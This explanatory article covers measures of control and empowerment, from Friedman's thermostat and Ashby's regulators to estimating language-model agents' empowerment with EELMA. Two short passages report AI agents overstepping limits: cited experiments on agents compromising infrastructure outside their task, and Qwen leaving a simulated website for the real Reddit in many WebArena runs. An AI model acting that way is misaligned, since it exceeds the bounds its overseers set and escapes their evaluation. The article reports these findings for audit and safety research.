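# Measuring how much of a variable an agent controls and how much its environment does

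## What it means to control a variable

A measure of control quantifies how much one system, the agent, determines the value of a variable and how much its environment, meaning everything outside the agent's boundary, does. The agent may be a thermostat, a pricing algorithm, a central bank or an AI model that operates software. The variable, called the target variable or Y, can be anything an observer can record, such as a temperature, a price or the share of a website's visitors who click on a link. Engineers, biologists, economists and AI researchers have all proposed measures of control, and these can give very different numbers for the same system. Much of the disagreement arises because "control" has several meanings that people rarely separate in conversation.

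Suppose a house stays at 20 degrees indoors in winter while the temperature outdoors swings between −10 and +10. The owner thinks she controls the indoor temperature because she set the dial. The engineer who installed the heating credits the thermostat, and the builder credits the walls. The blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Nick Rowe on what one should find in the records of such a house if the thermostat is good. The furnace burns more oil when it is colder outside, but the indoor temperature is correlated with neither the oil burned nor the outdoor temperature. An economist who has only these records, and who takes "no correlation" to mean "no effect", may wrongly conclude that the heating doesn't affect the indoor temperature.

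Economists call this Milton Friedman's thermostat, and they care about it because of central banks. According to the post, the US Federal Reserve has managed the money supply since the mid-1980s to offset changes in output and in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. The better it does this, the weaker the correlation between money growth and inflation, and the easier it is to argue that the Fed has no control over inflation.

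### Five questions

The owner, the engineer, the builder and the economist may agree on every reading of every instrument in the house. They are answering different questions, and at least five are worth keeping apart:

1. What could the agent change?
2. What do its actions change, given how it in fact behaves?
3. Does it hold the variable at a value?
4. What share of the outcome is its own?
5. What did it cause in one particular episode?

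Control over a variable can mean how much an agent could change it or how much the agent actually does. A furnace that could warm a house by fifteen degrees but stays off all summer has a potential effect of fifteen degrees and an actual effect of zero. The potential effect matters when assessing what a system might do, while the actual effect matters when reporting what it did. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explicitly defines empowerment in terms of an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent ever uses it.

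Changing a variable is different from holding it steady. A furnace switched on and off by coin tosses changes the indoor temperature a great deal but doesn't hold it at any particular value. A deep cellar stays at 12 degrees all year without any agent acting on it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition excludes the cellar because they treat a goal that comes about without any action as a foregone conclusion, which is also why humanity does not control the sunrise. In practice, to tell a thermostat from a cellar, someone has to open a window and see whether anything compensates for the cold air. The test for controlled variables is based on this idea.

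MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, make a related distinction between influence and adaptation. In their example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler and his grass gets greener, which is influence. He also turns it on *because* it makes the grass greener, and he might well change his habits if he had a type of grass that needed less water, which is adaptation. A sprinkler on a fixed timer can also make the grass greener, but it does so without adapting.

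Simple subtraction doesn't give each contributor's share when two contributors need each other. Suppose a furnace and a circulation pump together warm the house by 12 degrees, and either one alone does nothing. Removing either one loses all 12 degrees, so crediting each with the loss its removal causes gives a total of 24, twice the actual warming. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, are the best-known way to make such shares add up to the correct total. Even a single heater presents a further difficulty. If the furnace burned more on Tuesday because it was cold, credit for part of that day's heating arguably belongs to the weather.

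An average over many days does not show what happened on any one of them. A thermostat may keep a house within half a degree of its setting on 364 nights and fail on the night the pipes freeze. Whether its failure caused a pipe to burst depends on what would have happened that night if it had worked. If the power was out, the pipe might have burst anyway.

### Where the measures come from

The study of how systems hold variables steady developed around machines and animals together. Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), named the field after the Greek word for steersman and made feedback its central idea. In feedback, the difference between the desired and actual motion becomes a new input to the part that moves. One of Wiener's examples is a ship's steering engine. Friction on the tiller lets more steam in on one side, which pushes the tiller towards its proper place, so the engine's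 performance depends rather little on the load. Wiener also came to regard control and communication engineering as inseparable because both deal with messages, and many later measures of control are expressed in units of information.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined two roles that are still used. A disturbance is an outside influence that would change the variable if nothing compensated for it, and a regulator is whatever compensates. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The disturbances are the angle of the bird, the wind and the light. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, and regulation is good if the shot hits the bird whatever values the disturbances take.

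Ashby also found a limit on all regulators, the law of requisite variety. If nine disturbances would lead to nine different outcomes under any fixed response, a regulator with three responses can reduce the outcomes to no fewer than three. Chin and colleagues still list requisite variety among their four conditions for being in control. Ashby observed, too, that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target, so the owner of the house and the engineer can both be right.

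Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provided a unit of uncertainty that applies equally to temperatures, words and gene sequences. Judea Pearl's form of causal inference provided a notation for distinguishing what an action causes from what merely accompanies it. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how partners might divide what they earn together.

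AI researchers have drawn on all of these fields. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model has far more influence if millions of people can use it than if only its developers can. The measures of influence they mention include channel capacity (explained below), performative power, which is roughly how much a firm can change a population by changing its algorithm, and power in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" to AI often don't establish what control is. They define it as setting goals and achieving them. Measures of influence bear on how well an agent can achieve goals, but researchers in these fields have no good way to quantify its role in setting them.

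### Causes: watching and intervening

A causal graph is a drawing with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows can be labelled with numbers. For example, if one more litre of water makes grass 2 millimetres taller, the arrow from water to height gets a 2. In Mr Jones's garden, arrows run from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. If he looks at the sky before deciding whether to turn on the sprinkler, a third arrow runs from rain to sprinkler.

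That third arrow can mislead someone who only observes. Suppose half of all days are dry. On a dry day, the grass looks green with probability 0.2 without watering and 0.7 with it. On a rainy day, the probability is 0.9 either way. Mr Jones waters on every dry day and no rainy days. An observer therefore sees green grass on 70% of the days with the sprinkler on and 90% of the days with it off, and might wrongly conclude that watering makes the grass less likely to be green.

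If someone else turns the sprinkler on every day, whatever the weather, the grass is green 80% of the time (the average of 0.7 and 0.9). If they leave it off every day, the grass is green 55% of the time (the average of 0.2 and 0.9). The sprinkler therefore adds 25 percentage points, whereas the observer saw a loss of 20.

Taking over the tap is written do(A=a), which means setting the variable A to the value a from outside. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that leads into A and keeps the arrows that lead out of it. Salge and colleagues note that observed data are enough to find the effect of an intervention when one can rule out any common cause of the action and the outcome, and any influence of the outcome back on the action. The garden does not meet the first condition, because rain is a common cause.

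### Variance, entropy and information

Variance is the average squared distance of a variable from its mean. A room that is 2 degrees too warm half the time and 2 degrees too cold the other half has a variance of 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in degrees. Variances of independent influences add, so a draught that contributes 4 and a stove that contributes 5 contribute 9 together.

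Variance needs a numerical scale. Entropy needs only probabilities, and it measures how uncertain one is about a variable before looking at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair eight-sided die has 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually a good guess. Conant and Ashby consider regulation more successful the lower the entropy of the outcomes. They prefer entropy to measures like variance because it also applies when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

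Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a room is too hot half the time, and a warning light for this is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty about the room is 1 bit before looking at the light and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the light gives 0.53 bits of information about the room. Mutual information is symmetric, so the room gives the same amount of information about the light, and mutual information alone cannot show which of the two is the cause.

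For Gaussian variables, the ones that follow a bell curve, there is a short formula. If Y is the sum of a signal and independent noise, then the mutual information between the signal and Y is

½ log₂ (1 + signal variance / noise variance)

A signal of variance 3 in noise of variance 1 gives ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit.

An information channel gives the probability of each output for each input. Its capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. If a heating dial has four settings and each reliably produces a different temperature, the capacity from dial to temperature is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two settings produce the same temperature, the dial can produce only three temperatures and the capacity drops to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. An owner who never touches the dial sends no information through it, but its capacity stays the same.

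### The cooling example

A controller cools a server hall. It is the agent, and the target variable is the difference Y between the hall's temperature and its set point, which the operators record once an hour:

Y = D − A + N

D is the heat load from the servers and the weather, A is the cooling that the agent supplies, and N is noise from doors opening, people walking in, and anything else that affects the temperature. All three are measured in degrees from their usual level, so a negative A means less cooling than usual. D and N are Gaussian with mean 0 and variances 9 and 1. They are independent of each other and from hour to hour, which would not quite be true in a real hall because walls and air store heat.

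The agent reads D exactly and sets A = D. The heat load then cancels, Y = N, and the variance of Y is 1. With the cooling fixed at its usual level, A = 0, the temperature deviation would be D + N, with variance 9 + 1 = 10. In standard deviations, that is 1 degree with the agent at work against about 3.2 degrees without it. Four hours might look like this:

| Hour | Heat load D | Cooling A | Noise N | Y with A = D | Y with A = 0 |
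|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −4.0 |

In hour 2, a little more cooling would have brought the hall slightly closer to its set point, but the agent could not have foreseen the noise. The causal graph has an arrow from D to A, because the agent reads the heat load, and arrows from D, A and N to Y. An intervention do(A=a) deletes the arrow from D to A and leaves Y = D − a + N.

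*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), an exercise Cosma Shalizi set his students, describes almost the same system. The indoor temperature equals the outdoor temperature minus the control, plus noise, and the control has to follow the outdoor temperature one for one to keep the expected indoor temperature constant. Shalizi's control also has a noise term of its own, so a regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and control correctly estimates their effects as equal and opposite. Because the cooling agent makes no such errors, D and A are equal in every hour, and no regression on the logs can separate their effects.

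The agent can cancel the heat load perfectly only because it reads the load directly. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that use the cause of a disturbance from regulators that react to the error it has already produced. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. When its blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already signalled the cold. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation by cause can in principle leave none. The cooling agent regulates D by its cause but does not regulate N, so the noise passes into Y unchanged.

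## Fixing the agent, the variable and the comparison before measuring

The cooling example relied on several choices made in advance. The agent was the controller, excluding the operators who choose its set point. The target variable was an hourly deviation in degrees, and the comparison was a hall cooled at its usual level. Every measure of control requires such choices, and two auditors who choose differently can get different numbers from the same logs without either making a mistake.

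### Where the agent ends

Suppose the operators change the set point from day to day with a variance of 4, independently of the noise, and the cooling follows the set point exactly. The hall's temperature then has a variance of 5, with 4 from the set point and 1 from the noise. If the operators count as part of the agent, 80% of that variance originates inside the agent. If the agent is the controller alone, none of it does, because the controller only responds to a heat load and a set point that come from outside it.

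The boundary of an AI agent is harder to place because a language model does little without other software. A harness is the software that selects the model's input, carries out its actions and ends the run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as one model and one harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also includes the harness in the agent, and it treats task files and success criteria as part of the environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a third component, the scaffold, which gives the model its tools and memory.

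Memory is an awkward case because a model keeps nothing between calls except what the surrounding software puts back into its prompt (*Phronix*, 2026). Suppose an agent writes itself a note on Monday and acts on it on Tuesday. The note is part of the agent if the boundary includes memory. If the boundary includes only the model, writing the note is an action on the environment, and the environment then influences the model on Tuesday. The share of Tuesday's behaviour attributed to the environment therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn, even though the system is the same.

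Moving a decision across the boundary between model and harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in templates, so all models look alike. In the second, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. In the third, the model does everything, and differences between models appear, but the weakest models' scores mix bad decisions with clerical failures.

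An agent's harness and system prompt can greatly affect safety results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which the measured propensity of its agents to compromise infrastructure outside their task could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in OpenAI's research-evaluation setup. An auditor who tests only the research setup may therefore badly overstate the product's risk, while one who tests only the product and credits its good behaviour to the model may understate the model's risk in another harness.

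The problem predates language models. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a learner that receives a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The situations are equally common and the learner can't tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that makes A and B indistinguishable belongs to the agent, this prediction is always wrong. If the step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and 0.5 under the second. The learner has only one possible action, so it behaves identically and earns 0.5 on average under both.

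Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point from the quantities used in reinforcement learning to agency itself. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition takes a prior commitment:

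- **Boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, an example they take from Niels Bohr.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables someone has put into it.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
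- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

They call the four commitments together a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that some frame is necessary, but their further claim that the choice is arbitrary needs more care. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet a traffic officer has good reason to measure it relative to the road. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. For an audit, a sensible principle is to draw the boundary around whatever its reader could replace, switch off or hold responsible. A company choosing between models needs a boundary around the model,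 while a regulator who can act only against the whole product needs one around the product.

### What to record, and over what time

The cooling agent reduces the standard deviation of Y from about 3.2 degrees to 1, a factor of about three. Suppose the operators record only whether an alarm went off because the hall was more than 3 degrees from its set point. The alarm would sound in about 34% of hours with the cooling fixed and 0.3% with the agent running, a factor of more than 100. Both factors are correct, but a vendor would probably quote the second because it makes the agent look more effective.

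Finer records can also inflate a measure. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is stuck there. They measure its empowerment, the most information its actions could carry to what it observes next. At the start this is 1 bit, because left and right each have the same even odds of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or visiting the cue.

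A widely used software version of the maze also records the agent's position, giving 24 possible observations. Each move then produces different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start, even though the agent has gained no control over whether it gets the cheese. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. An auditor should likewise leave the agent's own actions out of the target variable, or the agent will seem to control it by definition.

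The result also depends on the time horizon. The maze agent's empowerment of 1 bit at the start covers only one step. It doesn't show that visiting the cue raises empowerment to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because the agent's three moves then have three predictable outcomes, or that entering an arm lowers it to 0. In the cooling example, an hour's cooling affects only that hour's temperature, so its measured effect six hours later would be zero. In a real hall, the effect would last longer because the walls store heat, and the measure would not be zero.

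### How often the agent takes each action

Suppose the last two of the heating dial's four settings produce the same temperature. An owner who uses only settings 1 and 2, each half the time, sends 1 bit of information to the temperature. Someone who uses all four settings, each a quarter of the time, sends 1.5 bits. Reaching the dial's capacity of about 1.58 bits requires producing each of the three temperatures a third of the time. The dial is the same in all three cases. The figure based on the owner's habits measures what the agent does, and the capacity measures what it could do. Weighting all settings equally measures neither, although people often do this when they have no data on habits.

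Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, make this point about causes in general. A cause is specific to the extent that it gives fine-grained control over its effect, as a radio's tuning dial does and its on/off switch does not. They measure the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

where the hat means that someone sets C by intervention. The causal mechanism fixes how E responds to each value of C. It doesn't fix how often C takes each value, and both entropies depend on that. Without a probability distribution over the cause, specificity is therefore not well defined.

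They apply the measure to a dispute in biology. Cells copy DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA) and often cut and rejoin the copy in different ways (alternative splicing). Many biologists regard DNA as the special, information-bearing cause of the product. One fruit fly gene, DSCAM, has 38,016 splice variants. Every neuron in a fly's brain has the same DNA, so the specificity of DNA across those neurons is 0 bits, while that of splicing is log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. For a class of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 variants each, DNA's specificity is 6.6 bits and splicing's is 7.2.

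Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017), accepts the measure but objects to the distributions. Griffiths and colleagues meant to use the actual variation in a population, but for lack of data they treated all splice variants as equally common. If a few variants dominate, 15.2 bits is too high. Using every physically possible variation is no better, because it would include somebody rewriting the genetic code after each step in building a protein, and the molecules that read the code would then be as specific as DNA.

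Weber would count only variation that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leaves the rest of the organism working normally. Two amino acid substitutions in a protein 333 amino acids long allow about 22 million variants, or 24.4 bits, well above the 15.2 bits for splicing. Weber argues that the wider range of variation does not raise the figure for splicing, because the same gene is unlikely to contain a second set of signals for different splicing enzymes to recognise.

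This reply may preserve DNA's special status, but it also strengthens the case for stating the distribution. Splicing has more causal specificity than DNA within one fly's brain, but less over the few generations that Weber's mutations might take. Weber (2017), in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, adds that which values are included can matter as much as their probabilities. The same problem arises with a language model, which could in principle output any string of characters. Almost all of those strings are gibberish, so instead of a uniform distribution over them, an auditor would do better to consider the outputs that plausible prompts could elicit.

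Even with the distribution settled, different causal relationships can have the same measured specificity. Ferreira Ruiz (2021) argues in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* that specificity combines two independent components, the repertoire of values and how tightly cause and effect are connected. A reliable on/off switch used equally often in both positions carries 1 bit. Now take a circular dial with four equally used positions, where each position gives its own station half the time and the next station the other half. The dial also carries 1 bit, although it has a larger repertoire than the switch and a looser connection between cause and effect.

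### What the agent knows and wants

An agent may be able to do things that it doesn't know about or would never choose. Wilson and colleagues separate these cases:

- **Objective empowerment** uses the true probabilities of what follows each action. It measures the control an agent could have in principle.
- **Subjective empowerment** uses the agent's own beliefs about those probabilities, and measures the control it believes it has.
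- **True empowerment** is what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and the limits its goals place on its choices. They say that they have no operational definition of it.

Suppose an AI model is working on a server where someone has left an administrator's password in a file. Before the model finds the password, its objective empowerment over the server is high, but its subjective empowerment may be low. A security auditor needs the objective figure, because the model might find the file tomorrow, while the subjective figure is more useful for predicting what the model will try today.

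To account for goals, Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions that an agent's preferences leave open. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one. An agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always 0. The cooling agent's is also 0, because it supplies only one level of cooling for any given heat load, even though it keeps the hall near its set point. Actual empowerment is therefore a poor measure of control if control means reliably achieving a goal, since it can be 0 for an agent that consistently pursues its goal.

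### Compared with what

Measuring the difference an agent makes requires a baseline, which is whatever would have been there instead. "No agent" is the obvious choice but can be ambiguous. In the cooling example, it could mean A = 0, which is cooling at its usual level, or cooling switched off, which would make the hall far hotter. Comparing the agent with a default rule, such as a fixed timetable, shows whether the job needs an agent that responds to the heat load. Comparing it with the previous system shows what the upgrade achieved, which may be very little if the old controller was good.

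When outcomes vary by chance, an auditor also needs to know how much they change between runs of the same setup. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The 9.5-point difference may partly reflect chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared the effect of swapping the harness with that of rerunning the same model in the same harness, using a different set of hard tasks. Each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median.

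Some harness effects were larger. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one harness led another by 14 points over two runs, but which harness did better varied from model to model. The 9.5-point gap may have been real, but an auditor should see reruns before crediting the harness, and shouldn't assume that a gap found with one model will hold for another. *MedicalHarness* accounts for this by splitting the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, the interaction between them and repeated runs.

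### The specification

An auditor should write these choices down before computing anything. Otherwise it is too easy to try several and report the one with the most convenient answer. For the cooling example, the specification is:

| Choice | Cooling example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The heat-load sensor, the control rule and the cooling unit |
| Environment | Everything else, including the servers, the weather, the doors and the operators who choose the set point |
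| Target variable | Y, the hall's temperature minus its set point |
| Resolution | Degrees, unrounded, recorded once an hour |
| Time horizon | The hour in which the agent acts |
| What the agent knows | D exactly, before it acts; nothing about N |
| Actions, for what the agent does | A = D |
| Actions, for what the agent could do | Any distribution of A with mean 0 and variance at most 9, the variance it has in normal operation |
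| Baseline | A = 0, cooling fixed at its usual level |
| Held constant | The set point, and the variances of D (9) and N (1) |

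## Measuring what an agent could change: empowerment

With the specification written down, an auditor can put a number on the first of the five questions, what the agent could change. The best-known such number is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. If the agent starts in situation s, takes action A and ends up in state S′, its empowerment is

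E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where the maximum runs over every probability distribution from which the agent could draw its action.

Causal specificity requires the auditor to know or guess how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment avoids this difficulty by taking the maximum, but the auditor still has to know what each action would lead to, including actions the agent never takes.

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a motive for animals and robots that have no particular goal. Their slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They also point out that an agent's empowerment depends on its situation, so it has a current value and an average over all the situations the agent might be in. An agent with a low average may still have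 high empowerment in a few situations, which a safety auditor would want to find.

Because most agents act more than once, the n-step form of empowerment treats a sequence of n actions as one compound action and measures how much information it could carry to the state after the last step. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid, where it can step in four directions or stay still. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box. A box that doesn't move blocks some squares and lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now choose among combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent's sensor doesn't register the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits even though the agent can push the box. An audit will likewise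 miss the agent's influence on anything that the target variable leaves out.

In this form, the agent commits to all n actions in advance, like a driver who plans every turn before leaving home. A closed-loop form lets each action depend on what has happened so far, so the driver can turn off when the road ahead is closed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop form that measures how much information actions could carry to the whole path of later states. This measure is never lower than the n-step figure, so it is safer for an auditor who wants an upper limit.

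### Finding the best way of acting

Assuming that the agent takes every action equally often simplifies the calculation but can hide a real choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all actions are equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because the agent almost never takes the unusual action. If the agent takes the unusual action half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which corresponds to a choice between two states.

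The problem can get worse over longer horizons. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions with different outcomes, but many sequences of actions end in a state it can't leave. Its effective number of options stays at 2 with the best weights, but with uniform weights it falls from 2 over one step to 1.14 over five.

The usual way to find the best weights is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Consider a heater with a faulty igniter. Pressing the button lights it half the time, and leaving the button alone never does. The algorithm works as follows:

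1. Give both actions the same probability, 0.5.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur overall. Here the heater would be lit 25% of the time and unlit 75%.
3. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from this overall mixture, using d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]. Leaving the button alone scores log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Pressing it scores ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits.
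4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives 0.536 for leaving the button alone and 0.464 for pressing it.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the average score stops changing.

| Updates | Probability of pressing | Score for leaving | Score for pressing | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
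| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The average score is the mutual information for that round's probabilities. At the limit, both actions have the same score, so shifting probability from one to the other can't raise the average. The heater's empowerment is therefore 0.322 bits. The best strategy is to press the button less than half the time, because pressing has the less predictable result.

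The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible sequences, which require about a million comparisons per round. A language model's single action may be a paragraph of text, so it has too many possible actions to list.

When variables are continuous and there is no noise, every different action has a different outcome, so empowerment is always at its maximum and doesn't distinguish one situation from another. Jung and colleagues solve this by adding a little noise to their simulations. They interpret the noise as the limited precision of real sensors and motors.

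### The cooling example

Even with noise in the server hall, the agent's empowerment would be infinite if it could vary the cooling without limit, because it could make the noise arbitrarily small by comparison. The specification therefore caps the variance of A at 9. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of this kind for simulated pendulums and flocks. With Gaussian noise, the best distribution of actions is also Gaussian and uses the full variance, so the formula for a signal in noise gives the capacity directly.

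If the heat load is unknown, the load and the noise both obscure the effect of the cooling. Their combined variance is 10, so

E = ½ log₂ (1 + 9/10) = 0.46 bits

If the load is known, only the noise remains:

E = ½ log₂ (1 + 9/1) = 1.66 bits

A degree of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree whether or not the agent knows the load. The figures differ because an unknown load moves the temperature about as much as the agent can, so the agent's choice is a weak predictor of the final temperature. An empowerment of 1.66 bits is slightly more than a dial with three reliably different settings provides, while 0.46 bits is less than a reliable on/off switch provides. Under the specification, the agent reads the load before it acts, so its empowerment is 1.66 bits. It would be 0.46 bits if the load sensor failed.

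Other agents can have the same effect as an unknown load. Suppose a second controller also cools the hall, and its cooling varies independently with a variance of 9. Even if the first agent knows the heat load, the variance of the noise it faces rises to 10, and its empowerment drops from 1.66 bits to 0.46. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as interference in this way.

The cooling agent uses none of this capacity. Because it sets A = D, the temperature deviation is pure noise, and an observer who knows how much the agent cooled learns nothing about the deviation. To use the full 1.66 bits, the agent would have to ignore the load and choose its cooling at random. The deviation would then have a variance of 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and its standard deviation would be 4.4 degrees instead of 1. High empowerment means that the agent could change the temperature a lot, but using all of that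 capacity would ruin the regulation of the hall.

### Estimating empowerment from what agents do

Because capacity is hard to compute, researchers often measure the information that actions carry under the policy the agent follows. This is called effective empowerment, or on-policy empowerment in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of this information over a set of policies that includes the agent's own.

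*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) estimates effective empowerment from transcripts of language model agents. Most tests of such agents check whether they complete hand-written tasks, and Song and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no list of goals. They pair a moment in a transcript with a randomly chosen later one, with nearby moments more likely. They then estimate how many bits of information the agent's current action gives about the later state beyond what the current state already gives, and average over many moments.

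Simple counting fails here because the same state can appear in many different words. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states. Their method, EELMA, gets round this in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A small neural network learns a matching task. Given the current observation, it has to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that also contains observations from other transcripts.
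3. The network learns the same task with the agent's action as an extra clue.
4. EELMA subtracts the matching score without the action from the score with it. The average difference is the estimate of effective empowerment.

The estimate is positive if the action makes the true future easier to pick out. The method is exact only with perfect training and unlimited wrong answers in each batch, so in practice the estimates are somewhat biased.

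#### Checking the estimates

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games small enough to compute empowerment directly. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves four disks between three rods. The rank correlations between EELMA's estimates and the directly computed values were 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means both rank the game states in the same order.

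The absolute values agreed less well. EELMA's average was 0.149 bits in the grid game, compared with a direct value of 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.295. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the game states, the grid estimate barely changed, but the Tower of Hanoi average fell to 0.025 bits. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's root-mean-square error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded puzzle. EELMA therefore seems better suited to ranking situations than to measuring how many bits of influence an agent has.

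The games were also small enough for Song and colleagues to compute capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to capacity, and their rewards fell too.

#### Websites and customer service

They then used EELMA to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated websites. On the GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. That is higher than the correlation for simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's page visits were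 (0.16), but with sixteen points the 0.39 could well be due to chance.

The result also depends on how success is scored, because the reward in these tests shrinks with every step the agent takes. On the Reddit site, o3 completed 17% of its tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three.

Qwen's results on the same site show a more serious problem. Qwen did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs (40.6%), it had left the simulated site for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. Its clicks still determined which pages it saw next, so EELMA counted them as influence. A safety auditor would want to know that an agent had left its test environment, but she could not tell from the empowerment estimate alone whether it had left or was just good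 at its tasks.

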